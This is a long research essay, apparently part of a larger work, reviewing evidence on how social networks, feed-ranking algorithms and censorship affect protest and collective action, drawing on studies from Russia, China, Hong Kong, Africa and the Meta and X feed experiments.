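Cities with many social media users differ from other cities in income, education and other ways that could affect protest, so a simple comparison is weak evidence that social media causes protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) addresses this problem by using a historical accident in how VK, Russia's most popular social network, spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited the university's students to join. Their friends and relatives at home followed. VK therefore started earlier in the cities those students came from, and it still had more users there five years later.

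The number of students a city sent to the university in Durov's time can therefore serve as an instrument, meaning something that could affect protest only by changing how many people used VK. Some cities always send many students to Saint Petersburg, so the economists also controlled for how many went several years earlier and later.

In December 2011, fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections set off a wave of protests. On the first weekend, 133 of the 625 cities in the study had a demonstration. The economists estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The effect was modest in absolute terms, with a thousand more users in a city of average size meaning about 50 more protesters.

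However, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. This distorted two control variables, each city's straight-line distance to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the instrument hardly predicts VK use. Its F-statistic, a measure of instrument strength for which 10 is a common minimum, falls from about 11 to 0.7.

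They blame the almost perfect correlation between the two distances and prefer to use driving distances instead. With driving distances, the F-statistic is about 14, and 10% more users raise the probability of a protest by 4.3 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18%. The margin of error is wide, with the effect on the probability ranging from 1.6 to 11.6 points.

The technical explanation is not entirely convincing. It is usually hard to separate the effects of two control variables that are almost the same, but here both distances clearly predict VK use. For a given distance from Moscow, cities closer to Saint Petersburg had more users, and they may well have sent more students there. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is better supported, because even without the instrument, cities with 10% more users had about 3% more protesters.

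VK seems to have brought people into the street by helping them organise rather than by turning them against the government. Of the 133 cities with protests, 87 had public VK groups for organising them. Cities with more users gave pro-government candidates more votes, and most posts about politicians were neutral, many of them jokes. VK use had no visible relation to protest in cities with fewer than about 23,000 users but a strong one above that level, much as a threshold model would predict.

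### The same number of users on two networks

Protesters also used Facebook, and its share of users varied by city. Enikolopov and colleagues measured the split between VK and Facebook as the chance that two randomly chosen users belonged to different networks. The chance is 18% if 90% of a city's users are on VK and 10% are on Facebook, and 50% if users are divided evenly.

They then compared cities with the same total number of users. In cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, a split index 13 points higher (about 81–19 instead of 90–10) was associated with 37% fewer protesters and a probability of any protest 7.5 percentage points lower. They found no significant relation in smaller cities.

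This is the closest any of these studies comes to the suppression claim. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, so the split kept few people from hearing about it, but it limited how many other discontented people each user could find. If six of the ten warehouse workers use one app and four use the other, all ten are online, but none can find the seven colleagues she needs.

But the economists had no instrument for the split between networks, and they warn that it may not have caused the difference in turnout. They did not recompute this result in their correction either. A ranking system would also split people differently. These users knew which network they had joined and could open an account on the other, whereas people quietly sorted into two groups by a single app would not know there was another group to join.

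### Phones without feeds

The early mobile phones that spread through Africa carried calls and text messages, with no ranking system that determined who heard from whom, so their spread tests the effect of connectivity alone. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) combined detailed maps of mobile coverage from 1998 to 2012 with news records of where protests happened.

The study used lightning as an instrument for phone coverage, which spread more slowly in stormy areas because frequent strikes damage phone equipment. Lightning was unrelated to protest before phones arrived, which supports the idea that it affected protest only through phones.

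Mobile phone coverage increased protest only during downturns. When a country's economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8–23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on which record of protests was used. The effect was stronger in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. Journalists may hear of more protests where people have phones, which would exaggerate the result, but surveys in which people reported whether they had protested showed a similar pattern.

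In *Liberation Technology*, their Microeconomic Insights article about the study, the two economists attribute about half the effect to better information and half to easier coordination. They warn that their data largely predate mobile internet and social media.

The pattern suggests that phones helped people act on grievances they already had. If so, hiding people from one another should matter most when times are hard, and it might not have to last long. In Ova's model, people join a revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they gradually get used to the new level. The opportunity for revolt lasts about (1/γ) × ln(Δ/ε) years, where γ is how fast people adapt, Δ is the size of the fall and ε is the smallest loss that would still bring them out. Drawing on research on happiness, he assumes that people get used to half of a loss in 1.4 to 3.1 years. If the fall is eight times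 the smallest loss that matters, the opportunity lasts three of these half-lives, or roughly four to nine years. An operator would then need only to delay a movement until its supporters had adapted. This follows from the model's assumptions, and the African data don't test it.

### What spread on Weibo after the censors had finished

The Chinese government removed calls to protest from microblogs but left much of the news about protests in place. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, then the country's main microblogging service, to find out whether a protest or strike in one city made others more likely elsewhere.

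They measured the connection between two cities by how often users in one forwarded posts from the other about unrelated subjects. Someone who forwards a post has seen it, so this measures who sees whom more closely than a count of accounts does. Cities with strong online ties usually have other ties too, such as similar industries, so the researchers also measured how protests had spread between the same cities before Weibo launched in August 2009 and subtracted that pattern.

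Through Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days by 34% of the average chance, and a strike raised the chance of another strike by 21%. Protests mostly spread to others about the same cause, and strikes to others in the same industry, but some crossed over, for example from protests about corruption to protests about the environment.

The effect on large waves of protest was even greater. Just before Weibo, the largest one-week wave reached cities with about 4% of China's population. The researchers estimate that by 2013 that share would have grown to 6% without Weibo and to nearly 15% with it. China's leaders tolerate many local protests but worry about ones that join up, so this is probably the effect they would most want to prevent.

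Strict censorship left little content on Weibo that explicitly helped to organise protests. Still, about four million posts mentioned protests or strikes, often with the reasons for them and expressions of anger or sympathy. These posts were apparently enough for protests to spread. People may have joined because they saw others act, as a threshold model would suggest. Qin and colleagues also consider that anger may have spread, or that people may have taken a protest elsewhere as a sign that the authorities were allowing protests for the moment.

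They conclude that autocrats face a trade-off, because posts about protests show officials where the trouble is but also help it spread. Downranking could ease that trade-off, since officials could still read a post that few people in other cities saw. The study did not cover downranking, so its findings only suggest this possibility.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In the coordination models, people become more willing to act when they expect more others to. Economists call such actions strategic complements. An experiment in Hong Kong found that people instead became less willing, which makes the actions strategic substitutes.

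Supporters of democracy in Hong Kong marched each year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China in 1997. The march traditionally drew tens of thousands, according to the American Economic Association. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 university students a week before one of these marches. They asked each student whether she planned to go, and rewarded her for accurately guessing how many fellow students planned to go and how many would actually go. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their fellow students really planned to go. Afterwards they asked who had gone.

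Students who had guessed too low now expected a larger turnout and became less likely to go themselves, while those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one and became more likely to go. Both effects were statistically significant. The most obvious sources of error would have produced the opposite result, since students who took a high number as a sign that the cause was good, or who wanted to please the researchers, would have been more likely to march after hearing it. The students reported their own attendance, but a separate check suggested they were willing to answer honestly about sensitive political matters.

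This contradicts the assumption, in both Chwe's model and the regime-change game, that anyone who stays at home gets nothing even if the others succeed. Real protests often benefit everyone. Suppose the ten warehouse workers need eight strikers to win a raise worth 4 to each worker, and that striking costs 1 in lost pay whether or not the strike works, with no risk of being sacked. If the raise goes to all ten, Rosa gains from striking only if exactly seven others do, because with fewer the strike fails anyway and with more it succeeds without her. She should therefore strike if the chance of exactly seven is above 25%. If the raise goes only to strikers, she should strike if the chance of at least seven is above 25%.

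| Chance that each colleague strikes | Chance that exactly seven do | Does Rosa strike if everyone gets the raise? | Chance that at least seven do | Does Rosa strike if only strikers get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | No | 23% | No |
| 70% | 27% | Yes | 46% | Yes |
| 80% | 30% | Yes | 74% | Yes |
| 90% | 17% | No | 95% | Yes |

When everyone gets the raise, Rosa may join the strike or go back to work after learning that her colleagues are keener than she thought. She joins if the news raises her estimate from 60% to 80%, but goes back to work if it raises it from 80% to 90%. When only strikers get the raise, such news never discourages her from striking. Encouraging messages increased participation in the online experiment by Korkmaz and colleagues, which rewarded only people who took part.

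Wanting to tip the balance can't explain much about a march of tens of thousands, because one more person almost never decides the outcome. Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for two other reasons. Students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown, and the risk of a crackdown may have mattered more to them. Some may also have wanted to show their commitment, which a small protest does better than a large one. In line with this, students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did.

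The researchers expect people's decisions to protest to be substitutes in long-running movements that demand rights from a partly democratic government, as in Hong Kong at the time. They expect complements to be more common in a one-off confrontation that ends with the fall of a dictator or the crushing of the movement. Being one of only a few protesters is more dangerous then, and there may be no later march to join instead.

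The size of the crowd people already expect probably matters too. The students knew that the march would happen and that many people would come. The experiment did not test people who doubt that anyone else will turn up, which is the situation in which hiding supporters is supposed to work. But it suggests that in a well-established movement, hiding supporters could bring more people out, so an operator who wanted to keep people home might do better to exaggerate the crowd.

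### Who comes back

A second experiment at the same university examined whether students who go to one march go to another. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend a 1 July march. They also varied how many students in the same subject and year received it. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Protest Experience and Social Networks in Protest Movements*, 849 students took part.

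The incentive to attend one march made students more likely to attend a later one, but only if a large enough share of their social network had also received the incentive. An earlier draft by Bursztyn and colleagues reports that attendance was still higher a year later, although the students' political beliefs and preferences had not changed. This suggests that they kept attending more for the company than out of political conviction.

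The two Hong Kong results can both be true. A student told that many classmates plan to march may expect a large crowd and feel less need to go. If an incentive shared among classmates leads her to march with friends, she may still be more likely to return.

The second result may matter more for a ranking system. If a platform showed a call to protest to only one person in each circle of friends, many people might attend once, but few would come back. Nobody would notice this from the call's total reach, which might look normal. The experiment supports this reasoning only indirectly, because it changed who had a reason to go, not whose posts people saw.

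### From connection to ranking

A social network can increase protest while its ranking system suppresses some of it. Suppose 1,000 people in a city would march without the app, 1,500 with the app as it now ranks posts, and 3,000 if it showed every call to protest to all the author's contacts. A study that compared cities with and without the app would correctly find that the app raised turnout by half, even though its ranking kept another 1,500 people at home.

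Ova is therefore right that the Russian findings don't refute his claim about feeds, but they don't support it either. The comparison would produce the same result if the ranking had no effect on turnout, or if it had brought out people who would otherwise have missed the call to protest. The VK and Weibo data are also from 2013 or earlier, before feeds like TikTok's appeared.

People are more likely to protest when they can reach others, at least when they have a grievance, and this effect may shrink if the same number of people are online but cannot see one another. How much of the effect a ranking system could remove depends on why contact with others makes people more likely to protest. As Cantoni and colleagues point out, studies of networks usually do not separate learning when and where to meet from learning how bad things are or how many others will come. Hiding willing people from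 one another would directly affect only what they learn about how many others will come, although a platform that hid the organisers' posts would also affect whether people learn when and where to meet.

People can also connect without any curation. A group chat normally shows every member the same messages in the same order, and members can see that it does. The organisers of the Italian protests of October 2026 used Telegram chats, and young protesters in Nepal and Morocco organised partly on Discord, another chat service, in 2025. Once people are in such a chat, a ranking system on another app can do little to hide them from one another, though it can still affect whether they hear of the chat. To separate the effect of ranking from that of access, researchers have to change the ranking for some users of a platform and not for others, as some have done on live platforms.

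## What have experiments on live platforms found?

Changes to how a platform ranks posts quickly affect what people see, how long they stay and sometimes whom they follow. Effects on political opinions have been small and have varied between experiments, and researchers have mostly detected no effect on offline behavior. But almost all of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while the claim about suppressing collective action concerns whole groups whose members can't see one another.

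### Friends' faces on election day

The clearest effect on offline behaviour came from a message encouraging people to vote. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested it on every adult in the US who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million people saw the message in a box at the top of their feed, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and photos of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same box without the photos, and 613,000 saw no box.

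The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the photos than among people who saw no box. The estimated effect of the box without photos was zero, give or take about half a point, but in a direct comparison of the two boxes, turnout was also 0.39 points higher with the photos.

A count of everyone who had voted, which is close to a public signal, had no visible effect, while photos of a few friends did. The photos may have worked because they told people their friends were voting, or because people realised their friends would notice whether they clicked. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Voting also isn't a coordination problem, since anyone can vote regardless of what others do.

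The message affected people's friends too. Users had 149 Facebook friends on average, and the researchers counted the ten or so each user interacted with most as close friends. For each close friend who had seen the photos, a person was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. The other friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the photos brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The estimate for friends is less certain, because chance could have produced an effect of up to 0.17 points per friend. But *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) reports that a second trial, in 2012, again linked mobilisation to close friendships.

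An operator who wanted fewer people to vote in one district could have left out the photos there, and few people would have noticed. But at these effect sizes, this would change the result only in a very close race.

### Three months with a different feed

For the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block a result. However, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, as saying that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Wagner still called the studies rigorous.

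From late September to late December, one experiment gave some users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. The participants were already heavy users. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. It did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

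Kelly reports in *Chronological feeds won't fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests* that participants gave similar answers about signing petitions, attending rallies and voting whether or not they had the chronological feed. The researchers had expected that feed to reduce political participation.

Another experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Reshares carry a call to protest from one circle of friends to the next, so an operator trying to stop a cascade might do something similar. The change cut the share of political news in participants' feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants knew less about the news afterward, but their political opinions did not detectably change. Everyone else on Facebook could still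 reshare posts, so the experiment blocked only the last step of a cascade, where a reshared post would have reached a participant.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment most like hiding sympathisers from one another. For half of the 23,377 Facebook users in the study, Facebook downranked everything from friends, groups and pages whose estimated political leaning matched the user's own, as strongly as it could without nearly emptying some people's feeds.

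| On a typical day | Normal feed | Like-minded sources downranked |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seen | 267 | 255 |
| Posts seen from like-minded sources | 143 | 92 |
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Share from sources with the opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |

After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Participants also didn't spend significantly less time on Facebook, so an operator who hid like-minded people from one another on this scale probably wouldn't drive them away. When participants did see a post from a like-minded source, they were more likely to respond to it than people with the normal feed were.

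Most of these results concern attitudes, but suppression can work without changing them. Participation is the more relevant outcome, and the Meta experiment with the clearest effect on it took people off the platform altogether.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. Their measure of participation covered six activities, such as attending a protest, donating, signing an online petition and posting about politics. Staying off Facebook for six weeks instead of one lowered participation by 0.167 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram lowered it by 0.090.

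The drop came mainly from posting about politics and signing petitions online, which are hard to do on a platform after leaving it. Turnout did not change significantly, but the researchers could rule out only effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with the 2010 finding that friends' photos raised turnout by 0.39 points.

The deactivation experiment, like the VK study, tests connectivity more than curation. It cut people off only partly, because participants could still use WhatsApp and Messenger and kept any group chats they had there. A separate Meta experiment that removed political ads for six weeks also had no detectable effect on participation, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

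### The feed that changed during the experiment

After the election, while the experiments were still running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Its staff called these "break-glass" measures. They altered the normal feed that the experiments used for comparison, so for part of the experiments that feed was not the usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published study of the chronological feed did not report these changes.

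Bagchi and colleagues found in another set of Meta data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during roughly this period. The published study had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and much of this gap may have come from the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two periods don't match exactly, that the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently, and that a surge of false stories after the election could have hidden part of the drop.

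Their criticism affects the findings about misinformation more directly than those about participation, but participants in the comparison group may also have seen fewer posts urging them to contest the result. Nobody outside Meta can say how many fewer, and the exact dates and effects of most of the changes are not public. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register plans for experiments, so a company could in theory improve its ranking while it knew that academics were studying it.

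### The algorithm changes whom people follow

The Meta experiments mostly took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people start using one. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, working without X's help, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people in each group had to switch.

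| Change in percentage points | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

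All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant except the one for activists' accounts, which falls just short. None of those in the right-hand column is significant. A more detailed analysis found a significant increase in the share of conservative activists among the accounts people followed. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

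Gauthier and colleagues think whom people followed explains the difference between the columns. The ranked feed showed people more posts by activists and fewer by news organisations. Some people then followed conservative activists and still saw their posts when the ranking was off. People who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If their explanation is right, the Meta experiments may have found no change in attitudes because the algorithm had already shaped whom participants followed.

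The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence on opinions. The researchers had data on followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, so the 3.7-point difference amounts to about ten people. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the default, for instance in wanting more control over what they read. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured differences but can't rule out unmeasured ones.

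For collective action, the effect on following matters more than the effect on opinions, because ranking can lastingly change who sees whom. In this case, the algorithm introduced people to activists. An algorithm that never showed activists' posts to strangers could keep those strangers from finding activists to follow, and switching to a chronological feed would not supply the missing contacts.

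The experiment also suggests how small groups might lose visibility without anyone targeting them. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. A strike call that three of the ten warehouse workers had liked would have competed for a place in the ranked feed with posts that had far more likes.

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has run trials that varied the new contacts suggested by its "People You May Know" feature. Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in 2022. Over five years, the trials changed how many weak ties more than 20 million people were likely to form. Weak ties led to more job changes than strong ones, though beyond a certain point, having fewer contacts in common no longer helped. The trials show that a platform can affect people's careers through the contacts it suggests. But they measured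 whether individuals found jobs, so they provide little evidence about whether a group could have organised.

### Reranking without the platform's permission

Outside researchers can also rerank a feed themselves. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, flagged political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days moving these posts down for some users and inserting more of them for others.

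People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. Both effects were close to the threshold of statistical significance, but they went in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, and questions inserted into the feed gave similar results.

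The extension downranked an average of 85 posts a day for each person in the group that saw fewer. Yet 74% of all participants, asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly. An operator who downranked one kind of political post might therefore provoke few complaints and lose little business. However, participants had agreed to install the extension, and they had less reason to be suspicious than people trying to organise collective action.

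### One treated worker among ten

If a platform hid the ten warehouse workers' posts about a strike from one another, researchers might try to test whether this kept them at work by restoring normal visibility for a random 1% of the platform's users. If Rosa were in that 1%, the chance that her nine colleagues were all in it too would be 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸. The chance that none of them were would be 91%.

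Rosa now sees that the other nine want to strike. But they still can't see one another, so she can't count on them to join, and she goes to work. The researchers conclude that visibility made no difference, although restoring it for all ten would have started the strike.

The reverse experiment would also fail. If the workers can normally see one another's posts and the researchers hide them only from Rosa, the other nine still walk out, and she probably hears about it at the gate and joins them. The researchers again find little or no effect, although hiding the posts from everyone would have prevented the strike.

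Treating more people helps surprisingly little. Rosa needs at least seven of her nine colleagues to be able to see what she sees.

| Share of users treated at random | Chance that all nine colleagues are treated | Chance that at least seven are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a billion billion | About 4 in 10 trillion |
| 10% | 1 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 39% | 95% |

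In the experiment on like-minded sources, Facebook changed the feeds of about one in 20,000 of its monthly US users. Iyer cautions that participants given the chronological feed still had friends with ranked feeds, which affected what those friends saw and passed on.

The 2010 voting message had the opposite problem. It reached 98% of users, so a group of ten friends had usually all seen it, but hardly any group had gone entirely without it. The researchers compared people who had one more or one fewer friend who was shown the message, then multiplied the effect by the number of friends. That works if each friend adds about the same amount, but it would miss a threshold effect, such as a group acting only once eight of its members have seen the message.

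In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues use the voting experiment, where the total effect was more than five times the direct effect, to show how far individual and collective effects can diverge. They warn that the collective effect can also be smaller than the individual one, because some reactions dampen an effect as it spreads. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "local" interventions, which change a few people's experience, and "global" ones, which change everybody's.

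People may also write differently when a ranking applies to everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025) points out that the Meta study of chronological feeds could not detect this. Workers may stop writing posts about strikes if those posts never spread, but altering the feeds of a few thousand people would not change what everyone else posts.

Another difficulty is that participants had usually been on the platform for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare removing a feature for a few weeks to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. They would still speak the language afterwards, even if the app had taught it to them. Similarly, someone who already knows which of her friends are sympathetic to a cause won't forget when those friends' posts disappear for three months. The people most vulnerable to suppression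 are therefore probably those who have yet to find one another.

The outcomes these experiments measured don't suit the question either. People can vote, sign a petition or post about politics whether or not enough others do. Attending a rally is closer to collective action, but these rallies would have taken place without the participants. None of the experiments measured what users believed others had seen, so none could detect a loss of common knowledge. The Hong Kong researchers asked students how many others would march, but they varied the information they gave students themselves, not what a feed showed them.

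### An experiment on whole groups

A better test would assign entire communities to different rankings, so that everyone in a group had the same experience. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how LinkedIn does something similar. When the company tried a new ranking on randomly chosen readers, each author had some readers with the new ranking and some with the old, so it couldn't measure how the change affected authors. It therefore sorts connected users into clusters and assigns each whole cluster to one version. Users in different clusters still influence each other somewhat, and LinkedIn's engineers estimate the remaining error from the structure of the network.

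Suppose researchers recruited several hundred groups of ten student tenants who had the same complaint about their rent. Members of each group would use an app to discuss sending a delegation to the university, which would receive them only if at least eight came. The researchers could compare four versions of the app:

| What happens to each member's posts | What the version would test |
|---|---|
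| All nine others see them, and a list shows who has read them | Common knowledge |
| All nine others see them, but nobody knows who has read them | Mutual knowledge |
| Three others see them, and those three also see one another's posts | Low reach within a clique |
| Three others see them, and those three don't see one another's posts | Low reach without a clique |

Comparing the last two versions would help settle whether it matters who sees whom when every post has the same number of readers. In Chwe's model it can matter a great deal, while in the picket-line model of Chitiva and Hernández it makes no difference to the total.

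Before the meeting, the researchers would ask each tenant how many others she expected to come and how many she thought knew that the rest were willing, and they would pay for accurate answers. Then they would count the tenants who came. If the versions changed turnout without changing these beliefs, the cause would have to be something other than common knowledge, such as reminders or social pressure.

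The experiment would need about 6,000 people, roughly a quarter of the number in the experiment on like-minded sources. If eight or more tenants came from 25% of groups with one version and 40% of groups with another, about 150 groups per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the four versions would take 600 groups of ten. Access to a platform is a bigger obstacle than size, though a browser extension like the one on X could work if every member of a group installed it and didn't use the phone app.

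An experiment that hid people's posts about a real grievance would be hard to justify ethically. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it, partly because they feared that an increase would do harm. Researchers studying an existing platform could avoid the ethical problem by leaving its normal ranking in place for some groups and only adding visibility for others. If the groups with more visibility acted together more often, the normal ranking must have been reducing collective action in some of the other groups, whether or not anyone intended it to.

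Many tenants would also talk in the corridor or start a group chat, which would shrink the differences between versions. The researchers shouldn't try to prevent this, because an operator suppressing a real movement would face the same problem. They could record which groups had another channel and use this to estimate how much a feed matters to people who have no other way to find one another.

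## Has anyone suppressed a movement this way?

Governments and platforms have deliberately limited the spread of political posts, but nobody has shown that a hidden limit stopped a group of willing people from protesting. The best evidence of deliberate limits comes from China, where researchers observed censors at work. Leaked documents and public statements show that TikTok and Facebook reduced the visibility of political material without removing it. Complaints from India and the United States in 2026 are harder to judge, because people could see their audiences shrink but not why.

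### What China's censors remove

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used software to download more than 11 million posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, before censors had reached most of them. When the software checked the posts again later, about 13% had disappeared.

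The researchers then looked for sudden bursts of discussion and compared the share of posts censors deleted during each burst with the share they deleted on the same topic at other times. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average when the burst concerned an event that could bring people together offline, and fell slightly when it concerned government policy or other news. One burst of the first kind followed the Fukushima nuclear accident, when a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off a rush to buy it in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but censors deleted many of the posts, apparently because it was drawing crowds that officials didn't control.

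In *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same three researchers opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own. Posts about real events involving collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other events. It made no clear difference whether a post supported or opposed the government. About two-thirds of the sites also held some posts for review before deciding whether to publish them. Readers can't notice that a post is missing if it never appeared, so this is harder to spot than deletion.

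Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) objected in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* that officials had used public consultations to invite much of the criticism that censors left alone. China may therefore tolerate less criticism than King and colleagues concluded, but this doesn't undermine their finding that censors target collective action.

None of these studies measured whether the deletions prevented protests. Qin and colleagues found that protests still spread through Weibo, but there might have been more without the deletions.

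The Chinese government also adds posts. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyses e-mails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of the southern city of Ganzhou. The e-mails contained more than 43,000 posts, nearly all by government employees, who rarely argued with critics. They mostly praised the country, its revolutionary heroes or the Communist Party, and they posted in bursts, some of which followed unrest such as the 2013 riots in Xinjiang.

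The researchers estimated from this one district that government employees across China write about 448 million such posts a year. Roughly half appear on commercial sites, where they make up one in every 178 posts. That is too few to change an average feed, but posted in a burst, they could push a grievance out of view for the few days when people might have acted on it. The study doesn't show whether the posts kept anyone from acting.

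### Why a ruler might prefer something people don't notice

Visible censorship can teach people how to get round it. On 29 September 2014, during large pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that millions of Instagram's Chinese users then acquired a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets past such blocks. The VPNs also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and censored Wikipedia pages. People who had shown no interest in politics began reading those pages, following Chinese activists on Twitter and discussing the Hong Kong protests.

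The reaction depended on taking away something people were used to. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half didn't use it, and students began to seek out politically sensitive news only after the researchers had encouraged them for a while. So people who lose access gradually, or never had it, may not look for a way to get it.

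Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. Navid Hassanpour (2014) argues in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* that this spread the protests to more places, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to find one another. But it was a Friday, when many people gather at mosques, and activists had already called for mass protests, so it is hard to tell how much the shutdown added.

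A shutdown or a ban is also a public signal. If the warehouse owner tore down a strike notice in front of all ten workers, each would learn that the others had seen it. Quietly showing the notice to fewer people has no such effect.

That advantage lasts only while nobody notices. *Im Schatten der Algorithmen* (2026), an article in the German trade union magazine ver.di publik, describes what happened to Nadja Glatt, who runs an Instagram account for a local branch of Omas gegen Rechts ("Grannies Against the Right"). She says the account was almost invisible for nine months. Instagram told her that it wasn't showing the account to strangers because she had broken its rules, but it never told her which posts had broken them. She asked her followers to like and share her posts, and the account grew from 30,500 followers in July 2024 to more than 116,000.

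Instagram denies that it "shadow bans" people, or reduces their visibility without telling them. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaign group, often hears similar reports but calls them anecdotal. Glatt's account might also have grown without the restrictions. Still, she could rally her followers only because she had found out about the restrictions.

### What companies have put in writing

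In September 2019 the Guardian published leaked moderation rules from TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance then owned. Moderators deleted videos that broke the most serious rules, but marked videos with lesser offences "visible to self", which left them up but limited their distribution. The rules restricted mentions of Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence, and criticism of any country's policies or political system. ByteDance said it had withdrawn this version of the rules that May.

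Later that year the German news site netzpolitik.org reported that TikTok had also limited the reach of videos by disabled people and others whom moderators thought vulnerable to bullying. TikTok admitted this and called it a mistaken attempt to protect them. The leaks show that a large platform already had labels for hiding posts without removing them, but not how often moderators used those labels on political videos or whether anyone missed a protest as a result.

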